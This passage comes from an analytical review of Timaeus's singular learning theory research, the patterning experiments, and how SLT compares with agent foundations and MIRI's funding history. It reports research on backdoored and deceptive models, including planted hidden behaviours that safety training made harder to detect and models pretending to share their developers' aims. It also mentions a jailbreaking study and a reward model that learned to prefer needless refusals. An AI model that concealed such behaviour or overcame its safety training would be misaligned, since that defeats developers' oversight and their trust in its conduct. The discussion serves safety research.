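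In two further experiments, the researchers changed the training data by hand. Shortening long runs of spaces broke up a cluster of spacing tokens in a map of the susceptibilities, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a similar cluster for brackets. These results confirm that susceptibilities reflect the training data, but the researchers did not use susceptibilities to choose the changes.

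### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The next experiment depends much more on SLT, because it works through the LLC. It uses a task from Li and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers to decide whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. For example, (()()) is correctly nested, but ))(( isn't, even though it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Li and colleagues left all incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets out of the training data. A network could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Its accuracy on the missing strings is near 1 if it checks the nesting and near 0 if it counts.

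Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the free energy formula favours whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would make one rule more complex without affecting the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 strings in 30 networks. Two kinds of string stood out when they compared the three networks most accurate on the missing strings with the three least accurate.

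"Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one type, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of the string. The susceptibilities suggested that adding more almost nested strings would raise the LLC of the nesting rule, and that adding more almost equal strings would raise the LLC of the counting rule.

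Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings of each kind and used them to replace other incorrect strings. They trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on missing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Up for nesting | Up for nesting, almost none for counting | 0.004 |
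| More "almost equal" strings | Up for counting | Down for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

The result for "almost nested" strings is impressive. The LLC changed as predicted, and all 100 networks then learned to count.

The result for "almost equal" strings is only a partial success. More networks learned the nesting rule, as intended, but the LLC of the counting rule fell when it should have risen. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the equation to hold, which is plausible because they had removed about two thirds of the original incorrect strings. The LLC still correctly indicated which rule would gain, but the susceptibilities did not correctly predict how the LLC would change.

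The direction in which patterning succeeded completely was also the less useful one. A bracket checker should use the nesting rule, but patterning raised the average accuracy for that rule only to about a half.

In hindsight, one can explain both results without SLT. An "almost nested" string has its only error at the end, so a network has to count brackets to detect it. In an "almost equal" string, the closing brackets often outnumber the opening ones early on, which a nesting check detects. A thoughtful programmer might have found such examples without measuring anything, though probably less easily before seeing the answer.

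### Style bias in a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) moved from toy tasks to a problem that AI companies have. Developers who train a language model on human feedback often first train a reward model to score answers, using pairs in which one answer is marked as better. In public datasets, the answer marked as better is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this into a strong preference for length. Language models trained with these scores can then pick up the same preference.

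Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs, starting from Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the model must score a correct answer above a wrong one. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in the Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard ones. The unmodified model chose correctly in 87.6% of the Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

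The researchers tried to control the model's loss on each of these three groups. They first aimed to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. A second target split each group into five subject areas, giving 15 losses. They retrained the model five times for each target.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
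| Unmodified | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three groups, so the fall isn't necessarily a bad sign. But accuracy also fell slightly on Normal comparisons, where style gives no clue, so the new model relied less on style without getting better at recognising correct answers. The gain on Hard comparisons was 36 points for chat but almost nothing for computer code.

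This reweighting badly hurt accuracy in one area, RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A helpful answer to these questions should score higher than a refusal, but accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The weights helped the researchers find the cause. In 2,112 training pairs, the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights. The researchers had swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs, so the new model learned to prefer some needless refusals. When they set all 2,112 weights back to 1 and retrained, about 70% of the damage disappeared and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. This is a good demonstration of tracing a fault to particular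 data, because they tested the explanation by retraining.

The finer target avoided nearly all of this damage and raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points. However, it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

The weights from the three-loss target also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2. They improved accuracy on Hard comparisons by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. The transfer within Gemma is useful because developers might be able to do that step on a smaller model.

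These scores probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing between targets. They had no fully held-out benchmark.

### Is this more than data selection?

AI developers already put much effort into choosing training data, and ordinary selection can work much better than patterning has so far. Wang and colleagues cite a Llama reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on a curated set of 26 million pairs, that scored 86.5% on Hard comparisons and 97.0% on Easy ones. The comparison is unfair to patterning, because the Llama model used about 350 times as much data and patterning only reweights an existing dataset. But it shows how much good new data can achieve without a theory of internal structure.

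SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a closer rival to patterning. It suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model. Its best gain on Hard comparisons was 10.3 points in its main version, and 13.2 points when its developers also used RM-Bench to choose the features. The two studies tested different models, so their results allow only a rough comparison, in which patterning did about as well. SteerRM takes much less compute because it needs no retraining.

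Wang and colleagues tested whether patterning merely penalised length. They reweighted the pairs by length alone and retrained once. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard comparisons but fell to 46.3% on Easy ones, and the RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. Patterning therefore did something subtler than apply this penalty. The researchers acknowledge that a gentler penalty might have done as well as patterning, since they matched the strength of theirs to patterning's weights instead of tuning it.

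In the reward-model study, Wang and colleagues did not directly compare their method with influence functions, the closest existing method. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain that susceptibilities are the same as Bayesian influence functions when the chosen properties are losses on individual examples. Wang and colleagues used average losses on benchmark questions, so their method is a form of influence-based data selection, as they acknowledge. Other researchers had already used influence functions to remove unhelpful pairs from preference data.

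Wang and Murfet distinguished patterning from data selection because patterning aimed to control a network's internal structure and not just its behaviour. Most of that distinction disappears in the reward-model study, because benchmark losses measure behaviour. The method still offers a systematic way to pursue several goals at once, and it gives every training pair a weight that people can inspect. But the study's changes were far too large for the equation to be accurate, and the researchers say the theory supplied only a direction. The bracket experiment is better evidence for SLT, even though its networks were tiny.

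### The argument of *You Are What You Eat*

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider case for this work. Like Hoogland's 2025 talk, it treats most alignment methods as ways of changing the training data, whether developers add examples of good behaviour or train on human preferences. The data shape structures inside the model, and those structures determine what it does in new situations. Two models can do equally well in training and in tests but behave differently later, because they reached the same answers in different ways. To be confident about later behaviour, developers therefore need to understand how data shape structure.

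SLT raises the worry that a model could learn a simpler shortcut that fails only in rare cases, even when the training data describe the wanted behaviour perfectly. If the shortcut raises the average loss by 0.0001 and its LLC is lower by 1,000, then, ignoring smaller terms, a Bayesian learner will prefer it until it has seen about 190 million examples. Correct data would eventually produce the right solution, but training might stop first.

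This calculation depends on the usual assumption that SGD behaves like Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' main evidence for it is the regression study by Carroll and others, which matched the theory on the order of events but not their timing. The argument can hold without this assumption, though, because neural networks often learn shortcuts, such as the reward model's preference for long answers, whatever the reason.

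The weakest step is the conclusion that deep understanding is necessary. Engineers often control things without fully understanding them, by testing them and fixing what goes wrong. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that this stops working under extreme conditions. People first built steam engines by trial and error, but as pressures rose and accidents killed people, safety came to require thermodynamics. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course, or that SLT would be the theory AI safety needs.

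The reward-model study is a small test of this step, and it doesn't support the strong claim. Theory gave the researchers a useful direction, but they chose the target and its strength by trying several, and they found the damage with a benchmark. Other researchers got better results with more and better data, so for a bias that people can easily measure, theory helped but wasn't necessary.

The case for understanding is stronger for dangers that developers can't safely test, such as a model that behaves well until it has real power. Trial and error is a poor plan there because the first error could be a catastrophe. Understanding may well be necessary in such cases, but patterning doesn't yet provide it. The method needs something to measure, and neither of the two patterning studies offers a way to measure deception.

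Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. They also point out that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions and so helps create its own training data. Both patterning studies used fixed datasets, so they do not address this problem.

### What happened to the four safety projects

Timaeus promised more immediate uses when it returned to Manifund in 2024. In August 2026, Hoogland posted a report on the four proposed projects to Timaeus's project page.

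| Project | What Timaeus planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding-based evaluation | A safety test that looks inside large open models as well as at their answers | Related work never published; some ideas went into the compressibility paper |
| Backdoor detection | A way to find hidden behaviours with versions of the LLC | Timaeus built no detector; someone else succeeded with a related method |
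| Simplicity bias and deception | Experiments on why safety training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | Became *You Are What You Eat* and patterning |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | A study of how very long prompts can overcome a model's safety training | Not done |

In early 2025 Hoogland expected to finish the evaluation project, by then called "singular psychometrics", by the end of March. He later explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas, including item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates question difficulty and test-takers' ability. This made the project less valuable. The compressibility paper is useful research, but it doesn't replace a safety evaluation.

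Timaeus deserves some indirect credit for the backdoor result. According to Hoogland, the successful project used the Bayesian influence function, which researchers at Timaeus helped develop. He didn't name the project or give any figures, so it is hard to tell how well the detector works.

The project on simplicity and deception led to the most research, but not to the experiment that Timaeus had described. Evan Hubinger and others had trained a hidden behaviour into a language model and found that further safety training could make the model hide it better. They suspected that SGD prefers simple modifications, and Timaeus wanted to investigate this with the LLC. The position paper discusses the problem in theory, and the patterning studies deal with brackets and writing style, so the original question is still open. Hoogland also credited the first patterning paper with work on reward-model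 biases, but those experiments appeared only in *Patterning in Practice*, a month after his report.

Hoogland pointed to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) in place of the jailbreaking project. The paper describes a search for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in small transformers trained on artificial sequences.

The appeal also described a fifth project, with the Gradient Institute, to measure how easily further training can undo a model's safety training. Timaeus said it had recently started this work, but Hoogland's closing report doesn't mention it.

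Timaeus didn't complete any of the four projects in the form it had proposed. This doesn't count heavily against Timaeus, because the appeal raised far less than its target and Timaeus had clearly marked every project except the jailbreaking one as unfunded.

A lack of money only partly explains why the projects were left unfinished. Timaeus had a much larger budget for 2025 and could probably have returned to at least one of them, but it had decided that other work was more promising. That may have been the right decision, but donors who gave because they wanted a backdoor detector or a jailbreaking study didn't get one from Timaeus.

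### Knobs and settings

In its review of 2024, Timaeus said it would focus in 2025 on techniques that could improve the safety of current and near-future frontier models. The reward-model study came closest to that goal, but it appeared in September 2026 and used open models well behind the frontier. In June 2026, Resolution's founders acknowledged that no alignment theory nonprofit, including Timaeus, had yet affected deep learning at the largest scale.

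Resolution also described a limit that more money for SLT wouldn't remove. It said SLT might show when and how to intervene in training, which it called "the knobs", but not what the model should do. Work on these interventions is also still at an early stage. Both patterning studies fixed the data weights before retraining began, and Wang and Murfet leave adjusting the data during training to future work.

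In the reward-model study, the settings came from RM-Bench, whose creators already knew which answers were correct. People won't always know this when a model is more capable than they are. Resolution hopes that scalable oversight will fill this gap, and that SLT will help predict which shortcuts the model might learn.

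## The comparison with agent foundations

Part of the argument for funding SLT is that training runs can contradict its predictions, whereas agent foundations, the older work, offered no such predictions. One way to check this is to ask what observation could count against a leading result in agent foundations.

### What logical induction proves

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove or disprove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help because it requires a perfect Bayesian to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, since both follow from the same axioms.

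The researchers, all at MIRI, imagined a reasoner who assigns probabilities to logical statements every day while a slow but reliable source publishes new proofs. They treated each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.5, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay bounded while the possible profits grow without limit.

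Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $4.50 by then. After that, each new share earns a guaranteed 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit.

A logical inductor is a reasoner that can't be exploited in this way by any trader who can work out their orders fairly quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Each day, the program combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

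Many other good properties follow from this one standard. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the long run. It learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular distant digit of π being a 7, if there is no quick way to calculate it. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

The program is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use", but they hoped that comparing practical methods with a well-understood ideal could help scientists design more reliable AI systems.

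### Why no checkpoint could refute it

Recording a language model's probabilities for mathematical statements at a finite number of checkpoints would not show whether it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its beliefs are changed on any finite number of days, for example by setting all its probabilities to zero on day 23. A trader can make only a limited profit from those days, and the definition rules out only unlimited profit.

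A Pythia model's 154 checkpoints can't establish whether its beliefs are those of a logical inductor. Absurd beliefs at every checkpoint could still be the first 154 days of a logical inductor, and a trader might start to exploit the model later even if its beliefs were sensible at every checkpoint.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no computer program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day by which a logical inductor will be confident of it. With such a program, one could decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

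In any case, the paper makes no claim about how neural networks learn, so a training run has nothing in it to test.

### What SLT researchers add to their theorems

SLT's claim that one solution gives way to another as data grows can be tested, which seems to distinguish it from agent foundations. Chen and colleagues calculated that their toy network should switch from the pentagon solution to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and their samples could have contradicted this. For ordinary training, Murfet's test requires the local learning coefficient (LLC) to rise when the loss drops, which researchers can also check.

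Watanabe's theorem on its own has the same weakness as logical induction. It describes the limit of infinite data, so no measurement on a finite dataset could contradict it. Training runs can contradict SLT's predictions only because researchers also assume that this limit is a good approximation at realistic dataset sizes and that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner.

Researchers could add a similar assumption to logical induction, for example that language models learn about mathematics roughly as logical inductors do. A model that can't yet calculate distant digits of π should then give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. If it didn't, the assumption would be wrong but the theorem would still hold. Likewise, in SLT, the loss and the LLC fell together in the list-sorting network, but this cast no doubt on Watanabe's proofs.

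The π experiment would be a weak test, since any well-calibrated predictor should pass it. SLT has an advantage here because researchers can estimate one of its quantities in a trained network, and they have spent three years comparing that quantity with training runs. The two fields therefore differ mostly in what researchers have done with the theorems, and less in the theorems themselves.

### What Open Philanthropy wrote about MIRI

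Open Philanthropy judged agent foundations partly by its connection to machine learning. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Four technical advisers and eight academics had helped review five recent results. One was an early version of logical induction, which only one adviser and one staff member reviewed because MIRI hadn't yet written it up. That staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

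Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. It also worried that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, because it suspected that safety research works best when closely connected to the latest research in that field. MIRI had just announced a second agenda focused on machine learning, but Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that this would add value either.

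These criticisms are about relevance. Open Philanthropy asked whether solving MIRI's problems would make future AI systems safer, not whether an experiment could prove MIRI wrong. Testability is a separate question, since a theory could easily be relevant but untestable, or the reverse.

Logical induction then helped MIRI win a much larger grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed the result very positively. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' views, but the review had persuaded it, without any experiment, that there was a stronger case for MIRI's research having "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

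| Year | Grant to MIRI | Open Philanthropy's stated view |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Still sceptical, but impressed by the review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Much the same pros and cons; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Much the same pros and cons; a committee set the amount |

Open Philanthropy explained the 2019 grant in a few sentences, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry for 2020 repeats the explanation. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest to date and said that $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

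The four grants to MIRI total about $14.6 million, roughly nine times the $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy listed for Timaeus in January 2025 and about four times the highest estimate of what it gave Timaeus that year. The grants were for general support, so it isn't clear how much MIRI spent on agent foundations. But Open Philanthropy was willing to fund theoretical work for years without a prediction that could be tested on a training run.

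### Who makes the comparison

No funder seems to have publicly given this contrast with agent foundations as a reason for supporting SLT. Open Philanthropy came closest in its 2025 call for research, which set a higher bar for foundational work on agency but didn't compare that work with SLT.

Manifund's donors didn't make the comparison. The 2023 Manifund proposal didn't mention agent foundations. Richardson, one of the donors, cited endorsements from Kosoy and Wentworth, who both work on mathematical theories of agents. Another donor, in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, classed both interpretability and agent foundations as "basic research" and contrasted them with applied work such as overseeing AI systems.

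The contrast comes mainly from researchers and observers. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay apparently from 2023, makes it most directly. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. The essay argues that the more researchers assume about future AI, the more they can prove or measure, but the more likely they are to assume something false. Researchers in agent foundations assume little beyond the existence of some kind of agent, so they have struggled to make progress. The essay recommends assuming that future systems will be neural networks, and includes SLT among the approaches whose hypotheses researchers could probably confirm or reject.

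A commenter replied that this assumption might not hold for long enough. An aligned neural network might build a successor that works in a completely different way, and human values would have to survive that change too. A theory of neural networks might then be of little use for understanding the system that matters most.

*My hopes for alignment* makes a narrower comparison with infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. The piece's author found the philosophy insightful but was put off by the "giant stack of assumptions" the approach needed, and preferred SLT partly because of its experimental results.

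### Whether donors should ask for testable predictions

Testability can help donors judge research when they can't evaluate the theory themselves. Kidd and Gleave both admitted that they didn't fully understand SLT, and Open Philanthropy still found MIRI's work hard to judge after an expensive review. Donors who can't follow a proof may be able to understand that a measured number fell when the theory predicted it would rise. They still need someone to tell them whether the measurement is reliable, but that is easier to judge than whether a new theory of minds is any good.

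Experiments, unlike proofs, can also show that researchers have chosen the wrong mathematics. A commenter on Altair's *Agent foundations* argued that a researcher could prove correct theorems for years without finding out that they didn't describe real agents. The commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents about the first very powerful AI if it doesn't apply to people or current AI models. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, where critics accuse researchers of choosing subjects that experiments can't test.

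*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related criticism of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It objects to a theory of deep learning whose only testable predictions are about future superintelligent AI, and argues that predictions about a hostile superintelligence should follow from a theory supported by evidence. It doesn't require evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

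Altair's main answer is that the relevant experiments aren't possible yet, because powerful agents don't exist and building one to see what happens could be fatal. Altair also thinks that today's models don't show the behaviour in question, and that researchers already have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it. Agent foundations is meant to find the right concepts, such as what it would mean for a powerful AI to be corrigible, or willing to accept correction.

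Researchers need a definition before they can measure anything, even though an experiment can't show that a definition is false. Patterning, for example, needs a target, but nobody has yet supplied a measure of deception. Agent foundations could be useful if it helped to define a safe target, even if it never predicted how a training run would go.

Altair still wants a theory that will eventually make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work, Altair didn't yet have one and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. Showell replied that his doubts came from the field's repeated failure to connect its ideal models to real systems. Donors can reasonably fund work at this early stage, but they have no obvious way to tell whether it is progressing slowly or not at all.

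History offers some support to both sides. One commenter pointed out that thought experiments and mathematics produced relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The anonymous critic answered that such theories succeeded only because scientists later tested and corrected them. Others questioned Altair's account of Turing, whose 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure logic, and Altair admitted to not being very confident about the history. Turing's work still shows that a useful theory can come before the machines it describes. Similarly, Watanabe published his book on SLT years before anyone could estimate the LLC of a large network, so a donor who insisted on tests with trained networks in 2009 would have turned him down.

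A theory can also be testable but have little to do with safety. In a 2025 talk, Hoogland gave the example of two models that behave identically in training, although one is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Measuring the LLC of both might show that they differ, but not which one is pretending. Susceptibilities predict how a model responds to a very small change in its data, whereas a superintelligent system might face situations nothing like its training. Hoogland suggested that, with luck, calculating further correction terms might be enough, as it often is in physics.

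In *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one participant argued that no test of behaviour can rule out a sudden betrayal later. Another agreed that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but thought many agent foundations researchers wrongly concluded that current systems tell us almost nothing about it. The second view seems more reasonable. Evidence from today's models is incomplete, but a theory that fails on them would need a good explanation for why it should work on later ones.

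It therefore makes sense for donors to look for testability, but not to require it for every grant. Testability helps most when a theory is meant to describe existing networks, as SLT is. For work on defining what people should want from an AI, donors could instead ask whether other researchers use its concepts.

### Experiments from the agent tradition

Some ideas from this tradition have since led to experiments. In the comments on Altair's post, the researcher Cole Wyeth gave an example based on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program and favours short ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without extra training, and reported that they apparently are. He also cited work by Peter Bloem, who apparently found that first training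 a network on similar artificial data makes it better at predicting text.

Wyeth made his prediction before the result, and it could have failed. But he himself called the connection "very loose". Many theories imply that a good predictor of text would be fairly good at predicting other patterns, so the result is weak evidence about agents in particular.

Evan Hubinger's work is a more useful example for safety. In 2019 he and others published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which described how a trained model might pursue its own goal while pretending to share its developers' aims. Resolution's agent foundations researchers count this paper as part of their tradition. Hubinger later helped run the hidden-behaviour experiment that Timaeus had hoped to follow up. The researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment didn't show that models become deceptive by themselves,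 but it did show that a concept from mostly theoretical work could lead to an informative test on a real model.

### Both theories in one organisation

In 2026 Resolution brought the two approaches into one organisation. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced that Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue research in the spirit of MIRI's former team. Garrabrant is the first author of *Logical Induction*. Coefficient Giving, whose advisers doubted agent foundations in 2016, is still Resolution's only funder, so it now pays for both agent foundations and SLT.

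This was only a partial change of plan. Resolution had listed agent foundations under game theory when it launched, and its founders expected that some of the field's deep ideas could improve methods for existing language models. They also described theory and experiment as separate filters for catching false progress. They thought even a formal proof would benefit from an experiment, because their theories would describe simplified versions of real systems.

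Gillen, who wrote the announcement, argued that safely building superintelligent AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of minds. AI developers, unlike engineers in most fields, can't reason precisely about situations that nobody has seen yet. The team wants to be able to ask more exact questions about how an AI will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Its first projects are about how concepts work, when one agent should trust another, and how to improve the foundations of game theory. Gillen also wants curiosity to guide the research, because researchers otherwise tend to drift away from the most confusing questions.

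The announcement doesn't promise predictions about training runs, and the team may not expect a finished theory that could make them. A commenter called Kaarel, presumably Hänni, had written under Altair's post that the study of thinking would keep growing new branches, as philosophy and mathematics do, and wouldn't end in a single final theory.

Gillen thought the team's research probably wouldn't help much if superintelligence arrived soon. Open Philanthropy's advisers had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier, though Gillen's doubt extends to most other safety research too. He thinks efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence are generally more important than technical research.

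The team joined partly to find out whether AI can speed up its work, but Gillen wasn't sure how much it would help. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automated research might make AI more capable and so leave less time for safety. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but he said that joining was not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else the organisation does.
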